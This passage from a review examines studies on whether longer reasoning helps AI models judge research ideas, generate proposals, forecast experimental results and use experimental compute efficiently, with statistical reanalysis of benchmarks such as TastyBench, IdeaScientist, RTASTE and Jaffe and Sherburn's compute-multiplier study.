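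Extra messages also let a model gather more evidence. In failed runs, the examining model labelled the main bottleneck as searching for information 53% of the time, extracting it from files 23% of the time, and reasoning only 3% of the time. These labels are rough, since the same model attributed 38% of the finished but wrong answers to reasoning errors. A comparison by task is more informative. Models got almost none of the questions about professors right without tools, but about two-thirds right with tools and 50 messages, because the files contained each professor's earlier papers. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on citations and barely changed on awards, which depend on what reviewers think of a paper.

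*TastyBench* (2025) also uses citations, but gives the model nothing to look up. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. A model condensed each abstract into a paragraph about the core idea, leaving out the results. A second model then compared the ideas two at a time and recommended which project to pursue. *TastyBench* turned those choices into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess, and measured how well this ranking correlated with the citation ranking.

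Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all ranked the papers poorly, even though they came out more than a year after the papers and could have learned during training which ones became famous. Telling the models that only citations mattered didn't help, and giving them longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

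*TastyBench* is a weak test of taste, as its authors acknowledge. Every paper in the set had at least 20 citations, so it contains no failures, and a model could be good at spotting hopeless ideas without being able to rank 38 successful ones. Citations also depend on the fame and computing power of a paper's authors. Nobody measured how well people do at this task, and *TastyBench* didn't vary reasoning effort. Citation records and publication decisions may be more useful as training data than as a test of an untrained judge.

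### Coming up with ideas

Longer reasoning gives models large gains on at least one measure of idea generation. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciAidanBench, a set of 155 open-ended questions such as how to detect a new fundamental force. The model proposes ideas one at a time, with its earlier ideas in view, until one is too similar to a previous idea or scores below 15 out of 100 for coherence. The model's benchmark score is the average number of acceptable ideas per question.

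Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 ideas per question with reasoning off and between 31 and 35 with it on. Because the underlying model is the same, this is a fair test of switching reasoning on. The model scored slightly lower with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens than with a limit of 16,000, and it used fewer tokens per response, about 5,000 compared with about 6,000.

OpenAI's o3 produced about 25 ideas whether its reasoning effort was set to low, medium or high. Mathur and colleagues read this as a plateau. However, o3 also used a similar number of reasoning tokens at each setting, so the experiment can't show what longer reasoning would have done.

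The score measures how long a model can go without repeating itself or becoming incoherent. A coherence score of 15 out of 100 is a very low bar, and nothing in the test asks whether an idea would work. The near-doubling also comes from a small change in each idea's chance of passing. If every idea passes with the same probability p, the expected number before the first failure is

p ÷ (1 − p)

An average of 18 ideas corresponds to a p of about 94.7%, and an average of 33 to about 97.1%, so reasoning cut the failure rate from roughly 1 in 19 ideas to 1 in 34. In practice, later ideas are harder because there are more earlier ones to avoid, but the general point holds. A model can check a new idea against its own list unaided, so we would expect reasoning to help with this kind of task.

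#### Finishing the proposal

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to research. Their system receives a problem that a 2026 paper solved, searches a library of papers from before 2026 and writes a full proposal. One agent looks for gaps in existing work, another borrows mechanisms from other fields, and a third writes the proposal. The reward combines a model's rating of the proposal, the proposal's similarity to what the real paper did, and the overlap between their citations.

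On 40 of these problems, Liu and colleagues varied only the number of turns that each agent could take. The average reward rose from 0.290 at the smallest budget to 0.465 at the largest. But the share of runs that produced a valid proposal also rose, from 60% to 100%. Liu and colleagues write that invalid runs score zero. In that case the average reward for a valid proposal was

0.290 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.48

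at the smallest budget, compared with 0.47 at the largest. The extra turns would then have produced more finished proposals but no better ones.

Two details make this less certain. The reward formula in the same paper gives up to 0.15 for following the rules of the process, even when the proposal is invalid. If every failed run earned the full 0.15, the average for valid proposals at the smallest budget would be only 0.38, which would mean that quality improved with a larger budget. The two averages also cover different problems. The 24 problems that the system finished on the smallest budget were probably easier than the other 16, which would lower the average at the largest budget. Comparing the rewards on those 24 problems alone at both budgets would show whether quality improved.

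#### Making many attempts

A laboratory could also generate thousands of proposals in the hope that some are good. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four areas of AI research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, and *IdeaTaste* compared them with papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The main score for ideas is the weighted share of the human papers' components (such as the problem, approach and research plan) that at least one similar proposal matched.

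This score favours large numbers of attempts because the model doesn't have to choose its best proposal. Comparison with the published papers identifies the best ones, just as a contest grader identifies the successful programs among 10,000 submissions. Yet even with groups of proposals up to 17 times larger, scores levelled off well below the human benchmark, which is how closely the 2026 papers match one another. On average, the models reached 18% of that benchmark. They often arrived at the same problems as the human researchers but seldom at the same concrete approaches.

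In the earlier mathematics examples, repeated attempts nearly always produced a right answer, and the difficulty was picking it out. Here the models' proposals seem to miss most of what researchers went on to do, so a better judge would have little to find. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the 2026 papers could draw on work that appeared after the models' cutoff. Several of the six models were also small and cheap.

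Zhong and colleagues tested whether models' proposals that match no published paper might still be good ideas that everyone overlooked. Experts reviewed the models' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and they rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest. The gap between the models' proposals and the human papers was smallest on presentation and largest on expected success.

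### Good designs for less valuable questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model wrote 15 proposals after reading summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisors. AI graders and doctoral students then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged question and design separately, choosing which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach us more if nobody yet knew the answers.

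GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. GPT-4 tended to compare states that adopted a policy with states that didn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from the effect of whatever led a state to adopt it. Models released in 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected, and nearly all of them beat Snyder's designs more than half the time. The graders mostly judged these models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

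杨 (2026) gives results for individual models in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a news report for the Chinese site DoNews. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design. No OpenAI model won more than half of the comparisons on the value of the question, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse there than some of the company's cheaper models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers on that measure.

The design results may slightly overstate the models' ability. A proposal can assume that the necessary records exist and that a natural experiment worked as intended, while a published study was limited to the data its author could get. The test also doesn't directly measure the effect of longer reasoning, because Hall and Myers compared different models. But the pattern is what we would expect from the training argument, since a model can check the logic of a causal design step by step to find a flaw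 but can't judge the value of a question that way.

### Which results isolate longer reasoning?

Few of these tests hold the model fixed and change only how much it reasons. The table groups them by what the researchers varied.

| What varied | Test | What changed in the score | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Baig and colleagues | Fable 5 rose by 12 points, and none of four other models improved in both formats | Agreeing with safety researchers |
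| Reasoning on or off | Mathur and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from about 18 ideas to 31–35 | Not repeating ideas or becoming incoherent |
| Turns or messages, with tools | Ye and colleagues | All 11 models gained 12 to 29 points | Finding evidence, finishing and forecasting |
| Turns or messages, with tools | Liu and colleagues | Reward rose from 0.290 to 0.465 | Finishing a valid proposal, and its quality |
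| Number of proposals | Zhong and colleagues | Levelled off well below the human benchmark | Matching what researchers later published |
| The model itself | Hall and Myers | Designs improved sharply in 2026, questions much less | Graders' preferences |
| The model itself | *TastyBench* | All the models did about equally badly | Predicting citations |

The biggest improvements came on scores that reward finishing, finding evidence or avoiding repetition. Only Fable 5's result on *TASTE* suggests that a fixed model picked better ideas because it reasoned longer. The other tests would be easy to extend. Mathur and colleagues could ask experts to rate the ideas Claude produced with reasoning on and off, and Hall and Myers could have one model write proposals at several levels of effort.

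### How disagreement among experts hides improvement

Disagreement among experts complicates any such test. In *TASTE*, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time before discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement across all judgments was still only 49%. Among judgments in which researchers felt strongly confident, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it.

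A simple model shows how this limits what a test can detect. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with the same probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

This is also the score a perfect judge could expect, because the answer key is one expert's choices and some of them are wrong. A perfect judge would score about 87% with 77% agreement, but only about 62% with 53% agreement.

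Disagreement shrinks improvements as well as scores. If a model picks the better proposal with probability q, its expected score on the test is

½ + √(2A − 1) × (q − ½)

At 77% agreement the square root is about 0.73, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as about 7. At 53% agreement it is about 0.24, so the same improvement appears as little more than 2. At 50% agreement the square root is zero, so no improvement shows up, however large. Under this statistical model, Fable 5's 12-point rise on *TASTE*, if it isn't luck, would correspond to a real improvement of about 16 points.

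The answer key in *TASTE* comes from strongly confident researchers, who may be more accurate than the people Baig and colleagues checked them against. If so, a perfect judge could score above 87%. Experts may also share a mistake, such as favouring whatever their field currently finds exciting. Shared mistakes raise agreement without making the answer key more accurate, and a model that makes the same mistakes could score well.

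The human graders in Hall and Myers's study did not consistently agree about which questions were valuable, but this is compatible with the finding that the models' questions were less valuable. If each grader independently prefers Snyder's question in 60% of pairs, the graders as a group favour Snyder, yet two of them will agree on any given pair only 52% of the time. Such data could reveal a general preference for Snyder's questions but couldn't show which of a model's questions were its best. Hall and Myers suggest that the value of a question in political science may not be objective.

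The same problem arises when experts give scores instead of choosing between two proposals. Two experts rated 50 of the proposals in the *IdeaScientist* study, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts, which Liu and colleagues describe as comparable to the agreement between people. But an average of two ratings contains less noise than a single rating. If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, a perfect judge's correlation with the average would be

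√(2r ÷ (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between the experts. For r = 0.56 this is about 0.85, so the AI judges have more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

Longer reasoning could help with some causes of disagreement and not others. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the reasons they disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A model that reads carefully and knows the literature could avoid both. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and settling these usually takes an experiment. In 21% of cases the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Longer reasoning can't show that one set of weights is correct, although a model could learn which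 weights a particular laboratory prefers.

A test also needs more pairs when experts agree less often. Suppose a model's choices at low and high effort differ on 30% of pairs, and high effort produces a real improvement of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 430 pairs if experts agree 77% of the time and about 3,900 if they agree 53% of the time, compared with the 92 pairs in *TASTE*.

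## Does longer reasoning help a model foresee how an experiment will turn out?

Forecasts of experimental results are harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than choices of ideas. Researchers can score every forecast, but only after running the experiment that a good forecast could have made unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* also tests forecasting, alongside its main measure of experimental compute.

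Even modest forecasts have some value. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave a research agent 24 hours on one H200 processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. The agent normally writes one program at a time and runs it. In their version, it wrote 15 programs at a time, compared them by reasoning about the code and earlier results, and ran only the one it judged best. The average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. When the agent instead ran all 15 each time and kept the best, with the extra runs left out of the time limit, the score was 0.748. Reasoning therefore captured about 42% of the possible gain. Small pilot experiments, which did count against the time limit, brought the score to 0.729, or 70% of the gain.

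### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents an early test of whether models can predict experimental results. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asks which did better on most of a set of at least three benchmarks. Both results come from the same paper, which makes the comparison fairer. The test has 1,585 hand-checked pairs, and at least one method in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

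GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that searched earlier papers. The reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But like *Tampered ML*, the test gives credit only when a model picks the right idea in both orders, so the reasoning models may have had some skill that the score doesn't show. For example, if o3 got 52% of pairs right in both orders and changed its answer on another 20% when the order changed, it would have been right in 62% of single presentations.

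Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners raised its score to 77.0%. Training it instead to write out its reasoning before answering produced a score of only 48%. The training examples were GPT-4.1's own explanations, kept only if they ended in the right answer. A model near chance often reaches the right answer by luck, so many of these explanations were probably unsound. The result is therefore evidence against this way of teaching a model to reason about experiments, but not against longer reasoning in general. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas.

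People find the task hard too. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic, picked after the fact, gives 60.0% accuracy. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons right (63.6%) on unpublished projects, whose results it couldn't have seen. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

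Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a written analysis of the data for a machine-learning task and asked which of two programs would score higher. It was right 61.3% of the time in thinking mode and 55.9% when it answered directly. Without the analysis, accuracy in thinking mode was 56.7%, so removing the analysis lowered accuracy almost as much as turning off thinking.

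### Effort sweeps on experimental results

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that more effort improves forecasts. Three models proposed and ran 288 changes to working programs on eight small machine-learning tasks. One change, for example, averaged in a second model's predictions and cut a text classifier's error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models were then given the task, the current code and score, and the exact change, and they predicted the new score.

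The main measure is R², the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual results explain. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea that a model ranks highest will on average beat the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does. The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Model | R², low effort | R², max effort | Share of the best idea's gain |
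|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 59% → 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 56% → 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 | 53% → 62% |

The margins of error at low and maximum effort overlap, but each model judged the same ideas at both levels, which makes the comparison more precise. Bansal and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra's improvement is unlikely to be chance and that the evidence for Opus 5.5 is almost as strong. Effort made little difference to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose R² was only 0.13 and 0.18 at maximum effort. Longer reasoning seems to have helped only the models that were already fairly good at predicting which changes work.

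Two features of the test may make the gain look larger than it would be in practice. First, the models had to reply with just a number and a one-line reason, so at low effort they had little room to work anything out in the visible answer. Second, half the ideas were meant to lower the score. An agent choosing among ideas that are all meant to help has a harder job, because their results will usually be closer together. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and luck in those runs limits the R² that any forecaster could reach.

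*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain from longer reasoning. Each question describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it, and asks which recipe will give the best result. The researchers ran every recipe ten times and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat the other recipes' best runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered about 76% of 500 questions correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers averaged 51% on a subset of 50 questions, and the best of them scored 66%.

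Ren and colleagues gave several models the same 50 questions at every effort level from none to max. The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance would explain, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a real gain of several points. The models rarely changed their answers when they reasoned for longer, which is more informative than the accuracy scores.

A harder set shows that the models were missing how the dataset affects which recipe wins. It has 25 pairs of questions. Each pair compares the same three recipes on two datasets, and a different recipe wins on each. A model that ignores the dataset can't get more than half of these questions right.

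| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 46% |

The average gain is 3.5 percentage points, or fewer than two questions out of 50. Opus 5 chose the same recipe for both datasets in all 25 pairs. Even GPT-6 Astra at max effort got both questions right in only three pairs.

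Missing facts can't fully explain this, because the prompt includes the code for each recipe and the rule or code that generates the data. That is enough in principle to work out the winner, although nobody could follow hundreds of training steps by hand. The models seem instead to have a fixed preference among recipes, and longer reasoning produces a longer justification for it. We would expect this if every train of thought shared the same error.

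### More thinking or more past results?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, compared longer reasoning with records of earlier experiments. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of 160 changes to the training of a small language model. They measured how well its predictions matched the results using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

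| What Opus 5 had | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Low effort, no records | 0.609 |
| Max effort, no records | 0.648 |
| Low effort, with records of 320 earlier experiments | 0.892 |

The records improved the ranking about seven times as much as the extra effort did. They also helped all 13 models that Wang and colleagues tried, and the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. This fits the argument that a forecaster eventually needs new facts more than extra time to think.

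However, the records took a lot of computing time to produce. Each experiment in this set-up took about 18 hours on an H100 processor, so 320 of them took roughly 5,700 hours. A laboratory that has already run the experiments can reuse the results, but one starting on a new problem has to have the model reason for longer or use records from other set-ups. Those records helped less than records from the same set-up. Adding 244 records from four other set-ups raised the average correlation across five language-model training set-ups from 0.63 to 0.73.

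Past results can also mislead a forecaster that doesn't account for how the new case differs. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a network's weights. A simple statistical method predicted an improvement because similar changes had helped in other set-ups. But this set-up already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036 on the study's error measure. Opus 5, which had no past results to draw on, predicted that the model would get worse by 0.035.

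*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models saw the first 20% of a training run and had to predict the rest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked as agents that could open files and fit curves in Python for up to 20 turns, and in one version could also search the literature. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer but changed the models' skill score by at most 0.11, on a scale where 0 matches assuming that the curve stays at its last value and 1 is a perfect forecast. By contrast, showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error by 39%. The agents' extra effort consisted of tool use and additional turns, so the study doesn't show what a higher reasoning setting would do.

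Models can sometimes forecast an experiment well without seeing results from related runs. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network early in training. Given a description of the change, both forecasting models correctly predicted which run would end with the lower error in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the error by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. All 36 pairs test the same code change under different settings and random starts, so the result is closer to one successful forecast than to 36 independent ones.

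### Forecasting one's own experiments

An AI researcher has to forecast experiments it has designed itself. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested this ability in six models, using seven language-processing papers published in roughly the previous ten weeks. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team. It read a paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. For each experiment, it set a pass criterion in advance, such as a difference of more than five percentage points, and then estimated the probability of a pass. It also ranked the five by how worth pursuing they were.

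The models proposed 415 experiments, and a separate AI engineer managed to run 412 of them, including the ones the agents had ranked last. Three AI auditors, and no humans, judged the results. Kanke counted 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that reviewers didn't find obvious. To test the auditors, Kanke had a model insert one defect into each of ten completed experiments. The auditors caught eight of the defects and flagged none of the originals.

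#### Did the agents' extra work improve their forecasts?

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment passed its test and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. A low average can simply mean that the outcomes were easy to guess, which is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of prediction markets, compares Brier scores with a base rate.

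Kanke also gave each set of experiments to a fresh copy of the model that had proposed them. The copy saw only the original paper and the five written plans, and couldn't search or read the code. The table includes the score for using each model's own pass rate and the average score of the fresh copies, both calculated from Kanke's results.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every experiment | 0.250 |
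| Pass rate on the other six papers | 0.240 |
| Pass rate of each model's own experiments | about 0.218 |
| Fresh copy of the same model | about 0.198 |
| Agent that designed the experiments | 0.192 |
| Average forecast of fresh copies of all six models | 0.179 |

The agents beat the base rate of 0.240, but part of their lead may come from accounting for how strict the tests were. GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed 20% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's passed 55%, largely because GPT-6 Astra usually set stricter tests. Predicting each model's own pass rate for all its experiments would close nearly half the gap between the base rate and the agents.

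The agents did not forecast measurably better than the fresh copies. The difference was 0.006 in the agents' favour, with a 95% interval from 0.021 in their favour to 0.009 against. Reading the code and searching the literature may have taught the agents little that was useful, or much of what they learned may already have been in the plans, which had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out.

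This comparison tests the effect of extra work rather than longer reasoning, because both the agents and the fresh copies ran at maximum effort and the study had no low-effort group. The only exception was accidental: Claude Opus 5.5 hit its output limit while leading six of its teams and wrote the 30 plans for those teams at medium effort.

#### Did they know which experiments were best?

The agents' top choice matched the experiment that the auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the agent had written first worked almost as well, with the top choice ahead by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases.

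The agents tended to write down obvious experiments first. Kanke had the models list natural follow-ups to each paper, and 61% of the experiments written first were on those lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The auditors also tended to prefer obvious experiments, and they had seen the results, which made them favour experiments that passed. An agent could therefore match their choice fairly often by favouring safe experiments.

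Teams cost more than single researchers and were not clearly better. In a team, two copies of the model drafted experiments separately, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth chose and revised the final five. Proposing and running five experiments cost an average of $23.93 with a team and $15.31 with a single researcher. Teams produced an average of 0.71 more experiments out of five that were sound, valuable and new, but the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52. For each $100, single researchers produced about 13 such experiments and teams about 11.

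The two smaller models appeared to gain the most. GPT-6 Luna went from 0.71 to 2.00 good experiments out of five, at a slightly lower total cost. Criticism and revision may help most when first drafts are weak, but with seven papers the difference could be due to chance.

### Forecasting world events

Studies of forecasting world events provide less evidence about reasoning length, because they mostly compare different models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested forecasts of events on the prediction market Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sports. A selection of reasoning and non-reasoning models had Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22. The leading commercial models were about as accurate as the market's prices and better calibrated (their stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened). *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also compares reasoning and non-reasoning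 models, at a single limit of 4,500 tokens. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work on a related skill, estimating numbers, which found no consistent gain from extra reasoning.

A model can be well calibrated without foreseeing which experiments will succeed. About 37% of the experiments in Kanke's study passed their tests, so a model that gave each one a 37% chance would be well calibrated but couldn't help anyone choose between them.

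Sports may also leave little for longer reasoning to improve. If an event really has probability p, the best possible forecast is p itself, and its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)

For a team with a 70% chance of winning, that is 0.21, which is within the range the models reached. Many experiments are more predictable than this. In *ArchitectureIQ*, the same recipe won all ten times, so a perfect forecaster could get every question right.

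## Does longer reasoning get more out of the same experimental compute?

A good forecast lets a researcher skip one experiment and use the chip time for a better one. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this benefit directly by giving AI models and human experts the same research problems and the same amount of chip time, then recording how quickly each improved its results. They also varied how much one model, Claude Opus 5.0, reasoned, so their study can test whether more reasoning makes up for running fewer experiments.

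### One model plans and another writes the code

The model under test plays the Researcher. It decides what to try, describes each experiment in words and reads a report of the results, but it can't write or run any experiment code. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing. A third model rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate code, and a fourth blocks reports that suggest what to try next. Because the Coder never changes, a Researcher that reasons for longer can do better only through the experiments it picks, the conclusions it draws and what it reads on the web.

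Splitting the work this way doesn't seem to distort the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, it was about as efficient as when it directed the Coder. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to pursue apparent improvements that were only noise.

The eight tasks are secret so that models can't train on them. They include choosing training data, training language models from scratch, fine-tuning existing models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one further task as an example. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error on clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool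 has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A natural first experiment gives each language an equal share, which means using the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher must then work out whether the junk pages, the repetition or the balance between languages adds most to the error, and testing each guess uses chip time.

Each run is limited to 40 hours of chip time, which thinking doesn't use up, and 120 hours of elapsed time. The elapsed-time limit seldom mattered, since the median model run took 48 hours and only 1.3% of runs reached 120.

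For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same limits but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline was the best attempt on each task, which is a demanding standard because a model's score was its average over six runs.

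### Turning scores into hours

The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach a score ÷ model's chip hours to reach the same score

Two runs seldom finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. In Jaffe and Sherburn's worked example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 hours and eventually gets to 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. The model's progress beyond 1 doesn't affect that figure, but it counts in the performance multiplier, which compares final scores and is 1.5 here.

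Each run has one chip and does one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. This doesn't imply that half as many chips would be enough, because a researcher who uses more chips to run experiments at the same time can't learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, as one with more time can.

The compute multiplier can make small differences in quality look large, because progress usually slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 10 hours and needs another 30 to reach 1. After 40 hours, a model that scores 0.95 gets a multiplier of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, while one that scores 1 gets 40 ÷ 40, or 1, so an extra 0.05 points quadruples the multiplier. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by factors of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn combine them with a geometric mean, under which a 4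 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. With only eight tasks, the result still depends heavily on which tasks they chose.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% CI 1.15–4.37), so it was probably more efficient than the best experts. The multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. These trends are across different models, so they aren't evidence about longer reasoning.

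### Opus 5.0 at three levels of effort

Jaffe and Sherburn found these results for Opus 5.0, with the best experts for comparison.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0, low | 0.58 (0.39–0.93) | 0.92 | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| Opus 5.0, medium | 0.97 (0.58–1.81) | 1.07 | 25.1 | 0.35 |
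| Opus 5.0, max | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.38 |

If the best expert on a task reached a given score in 20 hours, these multipliers imply that Opus 5.0 would need about 34 hours at low effort, 21 at medium and 16 at max. The model was clearly less efficient than the experts at low effort, but the intervals at medium and max are too wide to tell which was more efficient.

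The intervals for the three settings also overlap, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and an unusually hard task would tend to lower the multiplier at every setting. A confidence interval for the ratio of the multipliers at low and max effort would be more informative than the separate intervals.

Opus 5.0 did better at max effort than at medium while proposing fewer experiments, so the improvement probably didn't come from running more of them in 40 hours. The number of experiments is only a rough guide, because one experiment can include several training runs. As in other effort sweeps, higher effort can also mean more reading, and the Researcher could search the web.

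Final scores changed less than efficiency did. A simple formula shows why the two measures can differ so much. Suppose that the score grows with chip hours as

score = k × hours^a

where k and a are constants. A researcher who is M times as efficient gets as much from 40 hours as another gets from 40 × M, and so finishes with M^a times the score. If a is 0.25, doubling efficiency raises the final score by only 19%. The value of a is made up, but any task on which progress slows down will show a similar pattern. The larger number matters to a laboratory that needs to reach a known target quickly. One that wants the best possible result from a fixed budget should pay more attention to the smaller one.

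### Making the model think while it waits

An experiment can take hours, and the Researcher normally uses a waiting tool that pauses it until the results arrive. Jaffe and Sherburn built a variant, Super-Think, in which the model can't use this tool until it has written 200,000 tokens (counting both reasoning and visible text) or the experiment has finished. The extra thinking mostly fills time when the model would have been idle.

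Jaffe and Sherburn compared the low, medium, max and Super-Think variants on six of the tasks. The compute multiplier rose with the number of tokens the Researcher generated. Super-Think was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary max effort and cost 53% more in total. They equate the efficiency gain to about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate.

The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, where 1 means no change, so the data are compatible with no gain or a small loss. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a result at least this good would occur about 9% of the time even if the extra thinking did nothing. The steady rise across all four settings makes a real effect more believable than that comparison alone does. Average final scores rose only slightly.

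Jaffe and Sherburn read the transcripts and found that the model worked differently under Super-Think. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature much more widely.

Researchers can save chip time by deciding beforehand when to stop an experiment. In the data-selection example, they might cancel any experiment whose error is still above some level after an hour. Under Super-Think, the model cancelled an average of 3.4 of its roughly 23 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 of about 22 at ordinary max effort, though these averages may not cover exactly the same tasks. The human experts also cancelled experiments often. But cancelling experiments can't be the only way to use compute efficiently, because GPT-6 Astra cancelled almost none and had a compute multiplier of 1.60.

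Some of the gain may come from new information found through the wider reading instead of from longer reasoning. Running Super-Think with web search turned off would separate the two. If the gain remained, the model would have to be making better use of what it already knew and of its own experimental results.

#### How good are the predictions?

A prediction can save an experiment only if it is accurate enough to rely on. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that Researchers, both human and AI, had proposed on four of the tasks. The models could see the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments from the same run. The measure of error was

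scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| ÷ average change between earlier consecutive scores

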